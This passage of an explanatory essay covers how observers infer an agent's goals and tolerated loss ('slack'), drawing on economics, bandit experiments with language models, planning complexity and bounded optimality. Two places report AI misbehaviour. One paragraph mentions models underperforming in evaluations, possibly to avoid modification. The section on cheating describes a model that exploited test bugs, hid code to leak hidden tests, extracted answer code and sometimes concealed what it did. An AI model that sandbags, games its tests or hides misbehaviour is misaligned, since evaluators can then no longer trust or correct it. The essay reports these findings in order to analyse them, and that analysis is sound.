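Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest account of the agent's behaviour is not enough to dismiss such explanations. They divide an explanation into two parts: a *reward function*, which specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

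Suppose the treatment agent sees every patient's blood pressure but gives everyone d1, including patients with high pressure, for whom d0 works twice as often. Here are some explanations:

- The agent wants patients to recover but ignores blood pressure.
- It values prescribing d1 for its own sake, and maximises exactly.
- It prescribes d1 by reflex, whatever its goals are.
- It wants patients to stay ill, but it ignores blood pressure and always acts as if it had the opposite goal.

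Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can output the policy and ignore the reward function. More observation does not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the agent does in every situation.

The explanations can lead to different predictions when the situation changes. If a new version of d0 cures 95% of all patients, an agent that wants recoveries should switch to it, but an agent that values d1 for its own sake should not.

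Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes only a few extra instructions, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The reflex explanation consists of the policy and little else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. So is the explanation that the agent values d1 for its own sake. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that wants recoveries from one that wants illness.

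The last step of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because an account of human bias needs many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture may not hold for a simple program whose designers can describe its search method in a few lines. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, the problem of reversed goals remains.

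Observers therefore need *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another, and they often make the same ones. An observer might assume that an AI agent wants what its instructions specify, or what its training rewarded. Either assumption lets the observer estimate slack, but the estimate will be wrong if the agent has learned a different goal.

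### Random errors can also fit anything

An observer who knows the agent's goal can still explain too wide a range of behavior if they are free to choose how the agent errs. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) studies agents that add a random, mean-zero error to the expected utility of each action and take the action with the highest total. Boltzmann choice is the special case in which the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution.

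Haile and colleagues prove that without such a restriction on the errors, the model can fit any choice probabilities that are all above zero, both for a single agent and in games.

For example, suppose that every patient takes the second drug and the success rates are known to be 0.9 for d1 and 0.2 for d0, yet the agent gives d0 to 90% of patients. This behavior fits the model if the agent always judges d1 correctly but overestimates d0 by 0.8 nine times out of ten and underestimates it by 7.2 the rest of the time. These errors average zero, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.1 × 7.2. When the agent overestimates d0, it values d0 at 1.0 and so prefers it to d1.

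A success rate cannot be underestimated by 7.2, so an observer could exclude this explanation by limiting the size of the errors. Requiring the errors for both treatments to have the same distribution is not enough. Haile and colleagues show how to link two such errors so that one usually exceeds the other by a fixed amount, which again lets the model fit anything.

They also describe assumptions that make the model testable:

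- If swapping the errors of any two actions would make no difference to their joint distribution, the agent must choose better actions more often. An agent that gives d0 to 90% of patients then refutes the model.
- If the errors keep the same distribution when utilities change, an action must not become less popular when its relative utility rises. For example, if d1's lead shrinks from 0.70 to 0.30, the share of patients who get d0 must not fall.
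- If the errors also stay the same when an option disappears, the remaining options must not lose popularity. A pharmacy that runs out of d2 should not see fewer prescriptions for d0.

The last two tests require more than one environment or set of options. A good fit in a single environment is weak evidence, however many choices the observer records, unless the observer has an independent reason to restrict the errors.

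Haile and colleagues also cite experiments in which a single error distribution predicted people's behaviour poorly across different games, apparently because the errors varied with the size of the payoffs. An estimate of β, the sensitivity of choices to utility, from a test with low stakes may therefore be unreliable when the stakes are high.

### Testing for slack without knowing the utilities

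*A revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2025) gives a test for agents with a threshold that can be applied without knowing the agent's utilities or the size of its slack. It shows that choices fit approximate maximisation exactly when the strict preferences they reveal contain no cycle.

The observer needs a record of which options were available and which the agent took. They also need some pairs of options in which one is *objectively better*, meaning that the agent never takes the worse option when the better one is available. The agent reveals a *strict preference* for x over y if it takes x when something objectively better than y is available. A *cycle* is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point, such as x over y and y over x.

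Suppose an AI agent orders scanners for a hospital from two suppliers, A and B. Each supplier sometimes includes five years of free repairs, and we call these better offers A+ and B+. The agent always prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. The table shows two possible records of its orders.

| | Choice on Monday | Choice on Tuesday | Strict preferences revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | A, from A and B | B, from A+ and B | B over A | Passes |
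| Record 2 | A, from A and B+ | B, from A+ and B | A over B, and B over A | Fails |

An exact maximiser could not produce record 1. Choosing A over B on Monday would mean that A is at least as good as B, and choosing B over A+ on Tuesday would mean that B is at least as good as A+. A would then be at least as good as A+, which contradicts A+ being better than A. An agent with slack could produce this record. If A, B and A+ had utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an agent with a slack of 1 would reliably choose A+ over A but might choose either option in the other two pairs.

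No threshold can explain record 2. On Monday the agent takes A when B+ is available, so A must be better than B, but on Tuesday it takes B when A+ is available, which implies the opposite. Perhaps its goal changed overnight, or it failed to notice that repairs were free. Dziewulski points out that a satisficer could also produce such a record if its standard for good enough depends on the options available.

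The test works because if the agent takes x when z is available, and z is objectively better than y, then x must have a higher utility than y. The utility of x is within the threshold of z's, but the utility of y is not, because the agent would never take y when z is available. A cycle would therefore require some option to have a higher utility than itself.

To prove the converse, Dziewulski finds a utility function that respects all the revealed strict preferences. He then gives each option its own threshold, equal to the largest loss that the agent accepted when it passed that option over. (For infinite sets of options he also needs a technical condition.)

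An agent that passes may still not have a single slack λ, because thresholds can differ between options. Suppose A++ is the same scanner with ten years of free repairs, and the agent always prefers it to A+. The agent takes B when A++ is available, and A when only A and B are available. This record contains no cycle. But with a single slack, choosing B over A++ would imply that B is better than A+, while choosing A over B would imply that B is worse than A+. An observer who wants to use one λ for every choice must therefore check separately that a single λ fits the record.

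We can draw some definite conclusions from a record that passes the test. In record 1, B must be better than A, although the agent chose A when both were available, so B+ must also be better than A. The record does not determine whether A+ is better than B, since utilities that fit the data can rank them either way.

The test can also be used for prediction. To predict whether the agent might take an option from a new menu, the observer adds that choice to the record and checks for a cycle. Dziewulski proves that the choices that produce no cycle are exactly those consistent with the record. After record 1, the agent must take B+ from a menu of A and B+, because taking A would produce the cycle in record 2. From a menu of A+ and B+, it might take either.

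Passing is weak evidence of approximate maximisation if few of the possible choices would have failed. An agent that chose scanners by flipping a coin would pass on the menus of record 2 three times out of four, since only one of the four possible pairs of choices creates a cycle. With ten similar pairs of orders for unrelated products, it would pass on all ten only about 6% of the time. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025) address this with a statistical test that starts from the hypothesis that the consumer chooses at random, and accepts approximate maximisation only if the data provide enough evidence for it.

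### How much money an agent wastes

A record may fail the test for exact maximisation by a little or a lot. In 1973 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed a measure of the size of this failure for purchases, now called the *critical cost-efficiency index*. The index assumes only that the buyer prefers more of every good.

For example, an AI agent buys processor time and storage on two days:

| | Price of processor time | Price of storage | Units of processor time bought | Units of storage bought | Total spent | Cost of the other day's purchase |
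|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 | 4 | £10 | £8 |
| Day 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 | 2 | £10 | £8 |

On each day the agent could have bought the other day's goods and had £2 left. If it values day 1's goods at least as highly as day 2's, it wasted at least £2 on day 2. Otherwise it wasted at least £2 on day 1. Either way, it wasted at least 20% of one day's spending, and the index is 0.8.

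To calculate the index in general, the observer chooses an efficiency level e between 0 and 1. For each purchase, they assume the buyer likes what it bought at least as much as anything that cost up to e times as much. Setting e = 1 assumes exact maximisation. If no utility function satisfies all of these comparisons, the observer lowers e until one does. The index is the highest level that works or, strictly, the upper limit of the levels that work.

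Dziewulski connects the index to a buyer's imperfect ability to tell options apart. We would expect an index of 0.8 from a buyer that reliably notices an improvement only when it gets at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much of everything. The index is 1 divided by the smallest such ratio for which approximate maximisation fits the data.

The index measures waste as a share of spending, while λ is a difference in utility, so the observer cannot simply use 0.2 as a value for λ. A single bad purchase can determine the index, even if the agent chose perfectly on a thousand other days. A low index does not prove that the agent chooses badly, because the assumption that it prefers more of everything may be false, for instance if the agent has no use for more than two units of storage.

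### The smallest slack that fits

The same approach gives an estimate of λ itself if the observer can restrict the agent's world model and utility. For each combination they consider possible, they calculate the shortfall of every recorded choice and take the largest. They then choose the combination for which this largest shortfall is smallest:

smallest slack = min over world models and utilities of [max over choices of (EU(best) − EU(chosen))]

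The order of the two operations matters because the same world model and the same utility must account for all the choices. The scale of utility must also be fixed in advance.

Suppose the treatment agent works in three hospitals where nobody takes the second drug, so d1's lead in success rate is q − 0.3. The observer knows the agent has the correct probabilities and values a success at 1, but suspects that it subtracts a fixed amount from d1's value to account for d1's cost.

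| q | Treatment chosen | Shortfall with no deduction | Shortfall with a deduction of 0.225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | d0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | d1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | d0 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

If the agent cares only about success, its slack must be at least 0.30. Allowing for a cost deduction reduces this minimum to 0.075. The agent chose d1 at q = 0.45 but d0 at q = 0.60, where d1's lead was larger. No deduction can reduce the minimum further, because a larger one would make the choice at 0.45 look worse and a smaller one would make the choice at 0.60 look worse.

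This procedure gives a lower limit on slack, but an observer needs an upper limit to rule out an action. An agent with a slack of 0.5 could have made the same three choices. More data can raise the estimate but never lower it, unless the observer also uses the data to narrow down the agent's goal. Chetty's figure of 0.5% for frictions in labour supply is a lower limit of this kind.

An observer can get some evidence for an upper limit on the agent's slack by counting the times it could have made a serious mistake and didn't. Suppose it chooses 60 times when d1 leads by at least 0.2, and takes d1 every time. If it had an independent chance of more than 5% of taking d0 each time, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. The observer can therefore be fairly confident that such mistakes are rare in similar cases, but can't rule them out. The record is also weak evidence about how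 the agent would treat unusual patients. If 1% of patients have an allergy, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 did.

### Language models that know better

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which provides evidence that is usually missing for other agents. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this written reasoning to compare what a model worked out with what it did. They tested Google's Gemma2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, on *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between buttons with unknown average rewards and tries to maximise its total reward. To do well, the agent has to try enough buttons to find a good one.

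A standard method, called UCB, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried only a few times. The agent then presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 steps each. Its reasoning identified the correct button 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the *greedy* choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

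This looks like slack, since the model appears to identify the better action but takes another. A wrong world model is a less likely explanation, at least if the written reasoning reflects the beliefs that guide the model's choices. A different goal is harder to rule out. UCB gives up some immediate reward for information useful later, so an agent whose goal was mainly to maximize the next few rewards might well prefer a familiar button. The instructions were to get the highest total reward, but the model may have been pursuing a different goal.

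Another experiment suggests that exploration was the main difficulty. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, the largest version performed almost as well as UCB. Without that requirement, it tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten, and 45% when there were twenty. These failures were not necessarily choices between nearly equal options, because an untried button might be much better than the others. The percentages also don't give a value for λ, since they count mistakes without measuring how much expected reward the model lost through each one.

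The smallest model often failed in a different way, by repeating whichever action appeared most often in its recent history, even if that action had earned little. When one action had appeared many times, the model chose it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. The threshold and Boltzmann definitions both describe this behavior poorly, because it depends on how often an action has appeared and not on how good the action is.

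Schmied and colleagues reduced these failures by training the smallest model on the rewards from its own choices. The model then tried more of the buttons, and its share of habitual choices fell from 70% to 35% when its history contained few repetitions. An estimate of slack may therefore be out of date after a model's next round of training. The researchers studied only small and medium-sized models and call for similar research on frontier models.

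### Ability that a model does not use

A model may also perform badly because a task is too hard for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate this from a failure to use the abilities it has. They define *goal-directedness* as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance)

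A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it would build if it estimated heights just as accurately in the tower task.

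Suppose there are five blocks. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average total of 17.5 cm. If the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of the 2 cm it could gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Its regret compared with the best possible tower is 1 cm, half from limited ability and half from ability it did not use.

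Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

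This measure is closer to slack than ordinary task performance, because it compares what the model did with what it could have done. But it is an average, so it doesn't bound the loss from any single choice. It also depends on assumptions about what the model believes and wants. A model that stops measuring early might wrongly believe that two measurements are enough, or it might care about finishing quickly as well as the height of the tower. Prompts intended to motivate the models helped only somewhat, which is some evidence against their simply not having understood that effort mattered.

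Everitt and colleagues found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across their tasks, so an estimate from one task may help predict behaviour in another. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers left out runs that the models failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. They also could not test reasoning models systematically, because these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

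A model may also perform badly on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research on models that underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid being modified, though it describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. An observer who mistook this behaviour for slack would expect the model to perform just as poorly after the evaluation, when it might do much better.

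### When cheating counts as failure

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate of performance can depend on the goal the evaluator has in mind. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's *time horizon* on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup.

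By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on what the evaluator does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
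|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

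To measure a model's slack, an observer has to know what the model was trying to do. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.5, while an exploit passes the tests with probability 0.9. If the model shares the evaluator's goal of an honest solution, the exploit is worth 0 and choosing it means a regret of 0.5. If the model's goal is to pass the tests, the exploit is the best action and the regret is zero.

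These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model cheats because it has slack of 0.5, it would work honestly whenever honest work is better by more than 0.5. If it cheats because its goal is to pass the tests, it would cheat whenever an exploit is more likely to pass, however valuable an honest solution would be to the evaluator.

A mistaken belief could also be responsible, since the model may not have realised that a method was forbidden. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. But it also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules.

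Further experiments could help separate these explanations. An evaluator could state the rules more clearly, which should stop a model from cheating if it had misunderstood them. The evaluator could also remove the exploit and change nothing else. If the model then solved the task honestly, it had not cheated earlier because it lacked the ability. Neither experiment would be conclusive if the model could tell it was being tested, and METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment.

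## How computational limits create slack, and what greater capability changes

An observer who knows why an agent has slack can better judge how that slack will change when the agent gets a new task or a faster computer. One cause, which affects every physical agent, is that finding the best action takes time and memory. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that eventually finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

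### Why the best plan can be too hard to find

The treatment agent can compare d1 and d0 with a few multiplications, so a lack of computing power would not explain a poor choice between them. Planning is harder when earlier actions affect later ones. In a *Markov decision process*, a model of such a problem, the next situation depends only on the current situation, the action and chance. If the agent can see which situation it is in, it can work backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each situation at each step. With 100 situations, three actions and 20 steps, it has to evaluate only 6,000 combinations.

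Now suppose a patient has a chronic illness whose stage the agent cannot see. Each week the agent picks one of three treatments and then learns only whether the symptoms improved. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The best treatment in week 21 may depend on all the earlier treatments and results, and 20 weeks allow 6²⁰ possible histories, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

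The agent can replace the history with a *belief*, which gives the probability of each stage of the illness, without losing relevant information. But the number of possible beliefs is infinite. Even if the agent considers only probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 beliefs for an illness with ten stages and about 20 million for one with twenty.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in POMDPs is *PSPACE-complete*. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but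 most experts believe they do.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that for some partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited advance computation. Training is a kind of advance computation, so this suggests that no amount of training would produce a fast agent that maximises exactly in every POMDP.

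Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't make every POMDP tractable either. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that the 1987 proof covers only plans whose shortfall is exponentially small. Later proofs cover larger shortfalls. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within a fixed percentage of the best for every POMDP, unless all PSPACE problems are tractable. The 2022 paper also cites similar results for a fixed loss of utility.

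### What hardness results imply for ordinary problems

These results concern the worst case. If the usual conjectures are true, every fast algorithm falls well short of the best plan on some POMDPs, but those may be unlike any that a given agent will meet. Lusena and colleagues expect fast algorithms to come close to the best plan in many cases. An observer therefore can't infer from a hardness theorem that an agent has slack on a particular task, or how much slack it has.

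In a test problem called Tag, a robot searches a grid of 29 cells for a target that tends to move away from it. The problem has 870 possible states, so the robot's belief about the current state consists of 870 probabilities. Researchers considered Tag a serious challenge when it was introduced, but two years later an algorithm found an approximate solution in less than a minute. *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) reports that a newer algorithm took under 5 seconds. It explains that Tag is easier than its size suggests because the robot always knows its own position and is uncertain only about which of the 29 cells contains the target.

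Informative observations help more generally. Golowich and colleagues noticed that one of the 1987 hardness proofs uses problems in which the agent learns nothing about the hidden state. They consider agents with better sensors, such as a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. Their algorithm finds nearly optimal plans for these agents in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than polynomial time but much more slowly than exponential time.

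*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) extends this result to any problem in which the agent can guess the hidden state from its latest observation with at least some fixed probability of being right, whatever the state is. If that probability is 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about 1 in 1,000. If the agent knew which guess was correct, it could ignore everything before that guess. It doesn't know, so the algorithm tracks the probability that the last correct guess came one step ago, two steps ago, and so on.

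All these algorithms take longer as the permitted loss shrinks. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planning problem that is computationally hard to solve exactly but can be solved to within a loss of ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. Designers can make an agent's slack on such a problem as small as the available computing time allows, but they cannot efficiently reduce it to zero.

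Giving an agent more information can make exact planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) studies agents that see in advance where their next actions would lead. Exact planning takes polynomial time when they see one step ahead but is NP-hard when they see two or more, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The extra information cannot lower the best attainable utility, because the agent could ignore it, but a real agent may fall further short of it. The proof relies on specially constructed problems, and the difficulty may disappear if the agent discounts later rewards heavily.

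### The best program for the available time

Since no program can always take the best action in time, Russell and Subramanian propose judging agents by their programs rather than by their individual actions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its hardware can run would do better on average in its environment. Some program always meets this standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them scores best at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

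One of their examples is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for choosing a bin. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has an expected utility of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has an expected utility of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has an expected utility of 0.7. The utility is zero if no procedure has finished in time. The table gives the expected utility of four programs.

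| Program | Next letter always arrives after 6 seconds | Next letter arrives at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With 6 seconds per letter, the bounded-optimal program runs the medium procedure. Its choices are worth 0.2 less per letter on average than the slow procedure's, so its expected regret is at least 0.2. But an observer who knows the program can predict its choice exactly by running the medium procedure on the same letter. They can also predict that the machine will switch to the slow procedure if it gets 8 seconds per letter.

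More than one program can be boundedly optimal. When the next letter arrives at a random time, running the medium procedure alone is as good as running the quick procedure and then the medium one. But if the next letter arrives after 4 seconds, the program that runs only the medium procedure has no answer, while the other uses the quick procedure's answer.

The best program may be hard to find. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that for POMDPs, even finding the best policy among those with short descriptions is in a class of problems most experts consider intractable. An observer therefore cannot assume that training has produced a bounded-optimal agent.

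Psychologists apply a similar idea to people in *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. The researcher specifies the mental operations available to a person and how much time or effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances results against time and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions about the operations or the time and effort they take.

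Suppose, for example, that an agent's action has an expected loss of 0.1/n after n seconds of thought, and each second uses computing resources worth 0.001. The total, 0.1/n + 0.001n, is smallest at n = 10, where the action's expected loss is 0.01. If the resources used each second are worth only a quarter as much, the agent thinks for 20 seconds and the action's expected loss falls to 0.005.

If the stakes are instead 100 times higher, so that the loss is 10/n, the agent thinks for 100 seconds and loses 0.1. Its loss is ten times larger in utility but ten times smaller as a share of the stakes, so neither a fixed slack nor a fixed percentage describes this agent correctly.

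### Predicting an agent from its search method

The agent may take any action within λ of the best, and the observer can't tell which. A model of the agent's computation can narrow down the possibilities, because an agent that searches too little makes the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly.

Suppose a robot in a maze can leave by a near exit worth 0.6, three steps away, or a far exit worth 1, twelve steps away. It plans only five steps ahead, so it takes the near exit. An observer who describes the robot by its slack has to set λ to at least 0.4 to allow this choice, and then can't rule out either exit. An observer who knows the search depth predicts the near exit. If removing a wall puts the far exit only five steps away, the observer who knows the search depth correctly predicts that the robot will switch, while the one using slack still can't rule out either exit. The Boltzmann formula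 doesn't predict the switch either, since it uses only the exits' values, which haven't changed.

An observer may not know how far an agent searches, which is its search budget. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows how to infer both the budget and the agent's goal from its behaviour. The method assumes that the agent uses a particular search algorithm, then finds the goal and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most likely. It works for *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. A single run to depth 20 also shows what the agent would have done at every smaller depth, so testing all 20 budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

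In one experiment, Jacob and colleagues simulated agents that searched mazes to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their method predicted the next action correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the search depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β hardly differed between the agents. But the method had a large advantage because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure it assumes.

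The improvement was much smaller with human data. The method predicted 44.17% of chess moves correctly when it estimated a separate budget for each level of player, compared with 43.77% for an alternative that varied how strongly players relied on their first impressions. In a game where one player describes a colour and another identifies it, the method scored 84.0% and a Boltzmann model scored 83.9% when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped games by difficulty, the Boltzmann model did better, with 83.5% against 82.7%.

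The inferred budgets were still informative. In chess, they rose with the player's rating and the time allowed for the game, so an observer could use them to predict how play would change under a longer time limit.

A wrong model of the computation can also make predictions worse. An observer who assumes a search depth of five rules out the far exit, but the robot may go there directly if it remembers the exit from an earlier visit. A slack of 0.4 would have allowed both choices. The wider band is therefore safer when the observer doesn't know how the agent computes its actions. If they can inspect the program or test it on many new cases, a search model is more useful.

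### Cooperation without slack

Limits on computation can change an agent's behaviour even when it tolerates no loss. Slack was one explanation for why two agents might cooperate to the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that strict maximisers may also cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited.

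He represents strategies as *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's action determines the next state. A trigger strategy needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

In the 40-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the only profitable deviation against a trigger strategy is to defect in the last round alone. While the other player keeps cooperating, an automaton can do this only by passing through 39 different cooperating states before reaching one that defects. An automaton with fewer than 40 states therefore either cooperates throughout or defects earlier, which is no more profitable. So two trigger strategies are in an exact equilibrium when both players are limited to fewer than 40 states.

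This argument doesn't apply to larger automata, which can count the rounds. But *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) extends Neyman's result to automata whose number of states grows with the length of the game, as long as one player's limit grows more slowly than exponentially. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs come to include almost every feasible combination in which each player gets at least what it can guarantee for itself. An observer therefore still can't tell whether the players will cooperate.

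A limit on memory and a tolerance for loss lead to different predictions if the environment shows the players how many rounds are left. A small automaton then doesn't have to count rounds, so it can defect in the last one, and cooperation between exact maximisers unravels. But two agents with a slack of 0.05 per round, judged over the whole game, may keep cooperating.

### The observer's own errors

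The observer also has limited computing power. Suppose each expected utility they calculate may be wrong by up to η. The calculated value of b could be too high by η and that of a too low by η, so the true gap may be smaller than the calculated gap by as much as 2η. The observer can therefore exclude a only if

calculated gap > λ + 2η

With λ = 0.05 and η = 0.02, the calculated gap has to exceed 0.09. In the example where every patient takes the second drug, a calculated bound of 0.53 at q = 0.9 would be enough even if η were 0.23. Even for an exact maximiser, a calculated bound of 0.02 at q = 0.6 would exclude d0 only if η were below 0.01.

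Greater accuracy can require much more computation. An observer may need to simulate about 2,400 patients for each treatment to estimate its success rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, and four times as many to halve that error.

An agent's calculation errors create slack in the same way. If each of its estimates is wrong by at most ε and it takes the action with the highest estimate, that action can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε. To be sure of the agent's choice, an observer whose own errors are at most η needs to calculate a gap of more than 2ε + 2η between the best action and every other. This threshold treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. An observer who runs a copy of the agent's program will reproduce its errors and can predict its choice without this allowance, provided both runs use the same random numbers.

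Over a long plan the agent's errors can add up. Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that looks one step ahead and estimates how much utility it could still obtain from each situation it might reach. If these estimates are wrong by at most ε, its total loss is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent loses up to 2γε at each step, because the errors concern utility that is one step away, and the discounted losses sum to this limit. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, each step may lose 0.019 and the whole plan 0.38.

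An observer can rule out an action without finding the best plan. Suppose they want to know whether an agent will begin treatment of the chronic illness with d0. They first calculate how well the agent could do after d0 if it saw the true stage of the illness every week. This problem is easy to solve, and the answer is at least as high as what the agent could really achieve after d0. Suppose it is 14 good weeks out of 20. The observer then simulates a simple rule that begins with d1 and finds that it achieves 16. The best plan must do at least as well, so an agent that accepts a total loss of less than 2 good weeks will not begin with d0. If the two figures had been close or in the opposite order, the observer would have needed a tighter calculation.

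### Predicting the result without predicting the action

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an observer may be able to predict what a more capable agent will achieve without being able to predict how. For example, you can expect a chess grandmaster to beat you even though you can't always foresee their next move. If you could always do so by working out the best move yourself, you would play at least as well as they do.

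Chess ratings make such predictions precise. A player rated 400 points above their opponent has an expected score of about 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The calculation uses only the difference between the ratings and does not predict the moves. An observer with a copy of a chess program could also predict its moves by running it, so Yudkowsky's argument applies only to observers who have to work out good moves for themselves.

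Slack leads to a similar result even when the observer can calculate every utility exactly. Suppose an agent has n options whose utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once we know that the best option has utility M, the others are spread evenly between 0 and M, so each has a probability of about λ/M of lying within λ of the best. Averaging over the possible values of M gives an expected number of remaining options, including the best, of about

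1 + nλ

At a slack of λ = 0.05, 1.5 options remain when n = 10 and 51 remain when n = 1,000. An observer who guesses among those 51 will rarely be right, even though about 95% of the options have been ruled out. The slack would have to fall to 0.0005 to leave 1.5 options when n = 1,000.

The utility the agent achieves is much easier to predict. The observer knows it to within 0.05, because they can calculate the best utility and the agent falls short of it by at most λ. Even before calculating, they know the best of 1,000 options is worth about 0.999 on average, compared with 0.91 for the best of ten.

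The number of remaining options depends on how the utilities are distributed. Suppose that in some task, the number of options above a given utility halves each time that utility rises by 0.1. Then on average only about 1.4 options, including the best itself, lie within 0.05 of the best, however many there are in total. An agent with more options is therefore harder to predict only if many of the additional ones are nearly as good as the best.

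These predictions of utility also require the observer to know the agent's goal. An observer who is wrong about the goal may correctly predict that the agent will succeed but not what it will achieve.

### Does greater capability reduce slack?

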